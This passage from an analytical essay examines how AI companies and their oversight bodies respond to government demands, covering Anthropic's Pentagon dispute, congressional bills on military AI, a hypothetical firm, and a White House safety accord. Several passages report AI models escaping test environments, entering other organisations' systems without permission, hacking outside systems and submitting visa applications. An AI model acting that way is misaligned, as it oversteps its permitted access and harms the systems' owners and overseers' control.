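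But a few AI companies could themselves hold too much power. If every leading developer refused the same use, their boards would in effect be setting national policy. The argument therefore supports having several suppliers with different limits more than a veto for any one of them. In 2026 the Pentagon could turn to xAI, OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the disputed uses but did not decide whether the military could pursue them.

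### Leaving the decision to Congress

Abiri thinks neither a company nor the executive branch should settle questions such as whether AI should help choose bombing targets. He argues that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude, and that only legislatures, treaties and democratic publics can properly decide it. He credits Anthropic with explaining its values openly but says transparency does not confer legitimacy, because publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

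Abiri suggests that the public could help write the principles for AI systems, and that public bodies could interpret those principles in particular cases. As evidence that this could work, he cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. A model trained on it showed less bias and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

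The experiment shows that a company can collect the public's views and train a model on them, but not that 1,000 people have the authority to decide what an army may do. A sample of Americans also does not represent the foreigners an American weapon might hit. A legislature has a better claim to authority, at least over its own government.

Duffy also wants Congress to decide. She writes that a company's terms of service cannot and should not set the legal limits on AI in war, and points out that four senior senators had only sent a letter urging both sides to keep talking. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) proposes new legal restrictions on any military activities the public finds unacceptable and stronger protection for companies that sell to the government. Both measures are needed because a law on surveillance, for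 example, would not stop officials from punishing a supplier over some other restriction.

#### Bills on permitted uses

Several senators have proposed such limits. In March, the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) announced a bill covering surveillance, autonomous weapons and nuclear launches. The defence secretary could issue a written waiver of its limit on autonomous weapons, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from June.

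Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the bill that comes closest to addressing Amodei's worry about purchased data. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track the location of anyone in the United States, even with data from commercial brokers, unless a court order, a warrant or another legal requirement justified it. But its exceptions may defeat that purpose. Although one clause applies the ban to intelligence analysis, another exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, and the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that surveillance software is such a system.

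In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put milder limits into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but requires a way for people to supervise and stop the weapons.

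| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No lethal strike without human authorisation, unless the secretary grants a waiver | Ban on AI for mass surveillance | No launch by AI |
| Gillibrand | Ban on developing offensive, fully autonomous weapons | Ban on AI for mass surveillance | No targeting or launch by AI |
| Schiff | A designated commander must control the use of force | Ban on location tracking without a legal basis, with wide exceptions | A person must remain in the chain of decision |
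| Senate committee | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with a means of stopping the weapon | Less specific than the other bills | No decision to launch by AI |

The House draft required less. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and require it to preserve human responsibility for the use of force. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) found that the Senate proposals still left important gaps in civilian protection. The negotiated text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December may differ from both drafts.

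The committee's June draft would not have turned Anthropic's two bans into law. It would have permitted some weapons that Amodei thinks today's models cannot safely operate, and it would have done less about surveillance than the other bills. Even a much stricter statute would settle only what the government may do. A law can permit a use of AI without obliging a particular company to supply it, just as a doctor may decline to perform a legal operation. Congress would have to say separately whether, and when, an AI company must supply the government.

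A president can also veto limits on his own departments, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Whether or not they should, companies and officials will keep settling these questions by contract until Congress acts.

### Three demands on Larkfield

Suppose an interior minister orders Larkfield to search citizens' private messages with its model and list the members of an opposition party. The constitution clearly forbids this. All sides should support a refusal, because O'Neill and Thayer defend only lawful uses, and those who want legislatures to decide can point to existing law. A trust would be valuable here if it kept frightened investors from replacing the chief executive before a court could act.

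Now suppose the defence ministry wants to use phone locations it has bought to identify everyone who attended a protest. No law forbids it, but three-quarters of the public object. The ministry can tell its critics to vote for a different government. Larkfield can answer that it has no duty to sell this service, and that the ministry can ask another supplier. Those who want the legislature to decide could wait years for a new law.

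Larkfield should be free to decline, as long as it states its limit openly and gives reasonable notice if the ministry already relies on the model. It should not secretly weaken the system. The opinion polls are weaker support for Larkfield than they seem, because it would be just as free to decline a popular use. If the legislature debated the practice and approved it, Larkfield could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law, but it could still leave the work to others.

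Finally, suppose the legislature requires a two-month independent test before any company releases a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield's trustees sincerely believe that the delay would let a careless foreign rival take the lead, so they support the chief executive's decision to release the model untested and challenge the rule in court. The officials answer to voters, the law has no gap and the legislature has decided, so none of the earlier arguments supports Larkfield. But the company is as well protected from its investors as it was in the case of the interior minister.

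The earlier model of refusal shows how this could happen. The conventional Larkfield gave in once its expected loss reached $5 billion, and the mission-driven version at $20 billion. This example assumes that each version cares equally about the unlawful order and the testing rule, and that a court has a 90 percent chance of protecting Larkfield from the order but only a 10 percent chance of protecting it from the rule. The amounts are again invented.

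| Threatened loss | Demand | Expected loss | Conventional | Mission-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Unlawful order | $2 billion | Refuses | Refuses |
| $20 billion | Testing rule | $18 billion | Complies | Refuses |
| $60 billion | Unlawful order | $6 billion | Complies | Refuses |
| $60 billion | Testing rule | $54 billion | Complies | Complies |

When the threatened loss is $20 billion, the conventional company makes the better choice in both cases, while the mission-driven company wrongly defies the testing rule. At $60 billion, the mission-driven company does better because only it refuses the unlawful order. Courts help separate justified refusals from unjustified ones by making the unjustified ones more expensive. A structure that lets a company bear larger losses protects it from abuse but also weakens that effect.

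The *Massey* rule against knowingly breaking the law offers some protection. But if the board sues and a judge suspends the testing rule for a few months, Larkfield can release its model before losing the case. The trustees' reasoning is also plausible, since Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause, although it obeyed the export-control order in June.

Designers could reduce this danger by giving an oversight body only the power to make the company more cautious. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but has no known power to order one, so it could not help the company evade a testing rule. Similarly, trustees could have a veto over removing a use restriction but no say over adding a safeguard. These limits would not restrain a founder who controlled the company by other means. People will also sometimes disagree about which choice is cautious. For example,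 if the testing agency demanded a full copy of Larkfield's unreleased model, handing it over might reveal a danger to the public, but it would also give the government a powerful system that Larkfield could no longer control.

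## What would show that accountability mechanisms work

Limits on an oversight body's powers matter only if the body changes what a company does. An accountability mechanism is a duty, body or procedure that lets someone outside management learn of a decision, demand reasons for it and impose a consequence. On paper, Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's safety committee and OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general all meet this definition. Nobody has yet shown that any of them changed how an AI company responded to the government.

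### The attribution problem

A company's structure is only one possible reason it refuses an official's demand. Its founders may be stubborn, it may have enough cash to wait for a court ruling, or its staff may be ready to leave if it complies. If its rivals have accepted the same demand, refusing can also attract customers who dislike their choice. Anthropic had most of these advantages in 2026, so its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is consistent with almost any explanation.

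Separating the effect of the structure from that of the people means asking whether the same people would have refused at an ordinary corporation, and whether different people would have refused under the same structure. If Amodei would have refused anyway, the trust made no difference to that decision. If a more accommodating chief executive could have signed without being stopped, the trust could not have protected the two bans by itself. A refusal is evidence that a trust works if the people involved would have given in without it.

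Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the trust, wrote that Anthropic sees it as "a kind of modest experiment". The experiment has no control group, such as a company with the same founders and an ordinary board. The founders' voting share also makes it harder to tell whether the trust works. According to KSL, the S-1 justifies that share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the founders are the stewards, their refusal of a government demand would be weak evidence that the trust works.

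If a trust's directors stopped a chief executive from giving in to the government, that would be much stronger evidence that the trust matters than a refusal alone. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Larkfield's trust matters. Larkfield has a stubborn founder, so the chance of a refusal is 80 percent if the trust matters and 70 percent if it does not. A refusal should therefore raise the observer's confidence in the trust only to 53 percent. Suppose also that the chance of the directors overruling the chief executive is 20 percent if the trust matters and 1 percent if it does not. Seeing them do so should raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 95 percent. If it never happens, that confidence should fall only to about 45 percent, because even an effective trust would rarely have to step in. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why Anthropic's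 refusal is weak evidence that its trust matters, and why the lack of a public clash between the trust and the company's executives is weak evidence that it does not.

### Seven conditions and how the companies score

Outsiders could in principle check each condition in the table. The scores rest on public documents and press reports up to early December 2026.

| Condition | Would count for | Would count against | Anthropic | OpenAI |
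|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oversight body hears of a demand before the company answers | A dated notice to its members | Members learn from the news | Unknown | Unknown |
| It has its own lawyers and information | Lawyers and access to staff that management cannot withdraw | It relies on management's briefings | Unknown | Partly |
| It has acted against management | It blocks something management wanted, and the block lasts | Management wins every known conflict | No known case | Once, in 2023, under an earlier structure; reversed in five days |
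| People under pressure cannot remove its members | Only fellow members or a court can remove them | Members lose their seats during a dispute | Partly | Partly |
| It later publishes its reasons | Its own account, including any dissent | Only management explains | Partly | No known case |
| The commitment survives new leadership | A successor keeps it under similar pressure | A successor soon drops it | Untested | Untested |
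| An outsider can enforce it | Someone without a financial stake can go to court | Only insiders or investors can | No | Yes, two attorneys general |

#### Hearing of a demand in time

No known rule requires Anthropic to tell its trustees about a government's demand for new contract terms. The best evidence that accountability worked would be a dated message telling the trustees about Hegseth's ultimatum in February, together with their reply. Three days was long enough to send both. A similar message at OpenAI would show whether its safety committee saw the Pentagon's terms before the company accepted them.

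There is some reason to doubt that accountability mechanisms work at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is unclear whether those warnings reached the committee. If they did not, the committee would probably not hear about a call from the White House either, since fewer employees would know about it.

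Trustees also need their own lawyers. A company's lawyers represent the company, which may want to settle, so trustees who rely on them may never learn whether officials made a threat or only a request. The Reuters story published on KSL describes the votes, terms and committees in Anthropic's filing but doesn't mention separate lawyers for the trust.

The trust has an indirect source of information. According to loops, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. Delaware law lets directors inspect the company records they need for their work. Liddell is a former Trump White House official, which might help him judge how serious a threat is or make him more sympathetic to the officials behind it.

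OpenAI scores slightly better because its foundation can afford any lawyer and one of the foundation's directors, Paul Christiano, attends the company's board meetings as an observer. In that role, however, he learns only what management brings to the board.

#### Acting against management

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The firing therefore shows that a board may confront a chief executive, but not that it will do so to protect the mission. Anthropic's trustees have had no comparable public clash. AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic's trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that OpenAI's crisis made it dangerous to assume that real power matches formal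 power.

A trust could also work without blocking anything. If Amodei drops a plan because he expects the trustees to object, outsiders see no conflict, so they can't distinguish a trust that management respects from one it ignores. Internal drafts could show the difference, for instance if a clause was removed from a contract after the trustees commented on it.

#### Staying in office

The OpenAI directors who fired Altman were legally secure, but most of them left the board within days. An observer should therefore check both the rules and who remains after a dispute.

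Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from officials and from management. Investors' possible power to override them weakens that protection, as do one-year terms, if the trust still uses them. Lichtenberg reports that Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Christopher Stubbs in October, so half of the current trustees joined after the February standoff. Nothing suggests that anyone pushed their predecessors out, but outsiders can't distinguish a quiet removal from the ordinary end of a short term. Doing so would be easier if terms were longer and the trust published a reason for each departure.

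Stokel-Walker adds that the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier told him that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. At OpenAI, management cannot dismiss the foundation's directors, but many of them also sit on the company's board, where they share responsibility for the revenue that officials might threaten.

#### Explaining decisions and answering to outsiders

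Amodei and OpenAI both publicly explained what they did in February, but management's reasons do not show what the overseers thought. Anthropic's trust writes a commentary for the company's annual benefit report and could use it to say what it advised. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to publish much.

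OpenAI does better on enforcement, because two attorneys general can take it to court without owning any stock. In Fortune, Jesse Fried plays down the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement because those officials still require the foundation to focus on safety and security. He has a point, since a commitment is worth more when somebody can enforce it. But an agreement about safety may not cover a dispute over surveillance, and an attorney general who agrees with the federal government has little reason to sue.

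#### Surviving a change of leadership

Fried also says that a governance arrangement has to work for decades: "You have to look beyond who are the people there now." A change of leadership would be the closest thing to a test of whether different people would behave the same way under the same structure. Neither company has changed leaders since the dispute began.

At Anthropic, the full test may be many years away because, as Lichtenberg notes, each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares without losing their say. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trustees might appoint capable directors who see no reason to keep the ban on mass surveillance.

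An earlier test would come if Anthropic appointed a new chief executive while the founders still held their votes. If that person kept both bans under a similar threat, Amodei's personal convictions would become a less likely explanation for the first refusal, but the founders' convictions could still explain it.

### Secret demands and silent concessions

The public record leaves out many demands, and it omits concessions more often than refusals. Suppose officials make 20 demands of AI companies in a year, and the companies refuse 5 and give in to 15. Four of the refusals become public because they end in court, but only three of the concessions become known. To outsiders, the companies appear to have refused four of seven demands, or 57 percent, when the true figure is 25 percent.

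The public record can also understate how often companies refuse, if officials quietly drop most of the demands that companies turn down and disappointed employees tell reporters about the concessions. In either case, comparisons between corporate structures are less reliable, because a company that advertises its mission has more reason than others to publicise a refusal and hide a concession. It may therefore look firmer than an ordinary corporation that behaves identically.

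The government adds to the problem by keeping its rules secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the model-review framework before officials briefed them on it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked President Trump on 9 September to release the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that delays a model is following the framework or giving in to pressure that goes beyond it.

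#### Delayed disclosure

A company could write down each demand when it arrives and publish the record after, say, two years, unless a judge agreed to a longer delay. The record would include who made the demand, what they said would happen if the company refused, when the oversight body learned of the demand and what it advised. Most of the court documents from Yahoo's challenge to a 2007 demand stayed sealed until 2014. A fixed date would at least have prevented an open-ended wait.

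When a record was made matters as much as when it was published. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article about a bill on AI oversight, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. After a company's refusal becomes famous, everyone there has reason to remember having supported it. A dated copy held by an outside law firm would show that the record was made before then.

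The drawback of disclosure is that officials who expect it may write less and telephone more, so the company would have to take notes of the calls. Disclosure could also help the government by showing that what a company described as a threat was only a request.

#### Counting demands

Technology companies already publish how many requests for users' data they receive from governments. Since 2015, federal law has let them report national security demands only in ranges no narrower than 0 to 99. Such ranges would be useless for AI companies, because a company that had received one order to retrain a model would report the same range as a company that had received none.

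Those limits apply only to surveillance demands, however. Unless a demand is secret, that law does not stop an AI company from publishing the exact number of times officials asked it to drop a use restriction or delay a release, along with the agency and the outcome. Publishing this would take little work, and it would fill in the missing cases in the example of the 20 demands. But the count would depend on each company's honesty about what counts as a demand, because the most effective pressure may be a hint.

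#### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal a concession that both the company and the government want to hide. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give their directors a summary of the reports every quarter. At Anthropic, directors the trust elected would therefore see the summaries, though the law has no provision for trustees.

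SB 53 would help little in a dispute with a government, which it was not designed for. It covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, rather than those who negotiate contracts. The danger they report must be catastrophic, which roughly means it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who reported that Larkfield had secretly agreed to legal surveillance of protesters.

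A federal law on defence contractors comes closer, because it protects employees who tell Congress or an inspector general about an abuse of authority relating to a Pentagon contract. Such an abuse could include a threat that officials have no power to carry out. The law makes an exception for intelligence agencies. Neither law lets an employee give a classified demand to a reporter, or to a trustee without the necessary clearance.

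### The White House accord and its auditors

The newest oversight arrangements came at the government's request. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

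The accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. The signatories accepted no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Officials soon added a warning. According to the State Department, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first action by the administration's AI task force. The task force told companies to report such incidents and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Asking for incident reports is reasonable, but following a voluntary promise with such a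 warning comes close to informal pressure.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that by 31 December each company would form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee review compliance by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

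#### Who checks the auditors?

People who sell audits have complained that the accord sets no rules for auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), whose firm assesses AI systems and computer security, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both authors would profit from rules that kept out their competitors, but the worry is sound. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and readers of a favourable report would have no standard to judge it by.

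#### Can the accord's oversight check the government?

Oversight that a government sets up can sometimes restrain it. Inspectors general investigate federal departments from within and report to both Congress and the department's head. But they are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later held that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

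The accord's auditors are in a weaker position because they examine the companies' models, not the conduct of officials. An auditor would check whether Claude might break into a bank, but would have no reason to ask whether someone at the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the risk memorandum against the company. Audit firms may also be reluctant to upset officials. Schellman, for example, assesses cloud services for a federal approval programme, so part of its business depends on the government's confidence.

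An independent auditor could still check the government on technical facts. When the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the jailbreak in Fable was, the public had to decide which of two interested parties to believe. If an auditor had repeated Anthropic's tests and agreed with the company, officials would have found the worldwide restriction harder to defend. An auditor who agreed with the officials would have greatly weakened Anthropic's objections. An audit would have helped much less in February, because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should decide how the military uses a model.

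The accord's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, which could be useful in a dispute with officials. At the January meeting, any signatory could give the committee a list of every federal demand it had received and ask the auditor to confirm that the list was complete. The accord does not require this, but its published terms do not appear to prevent it.
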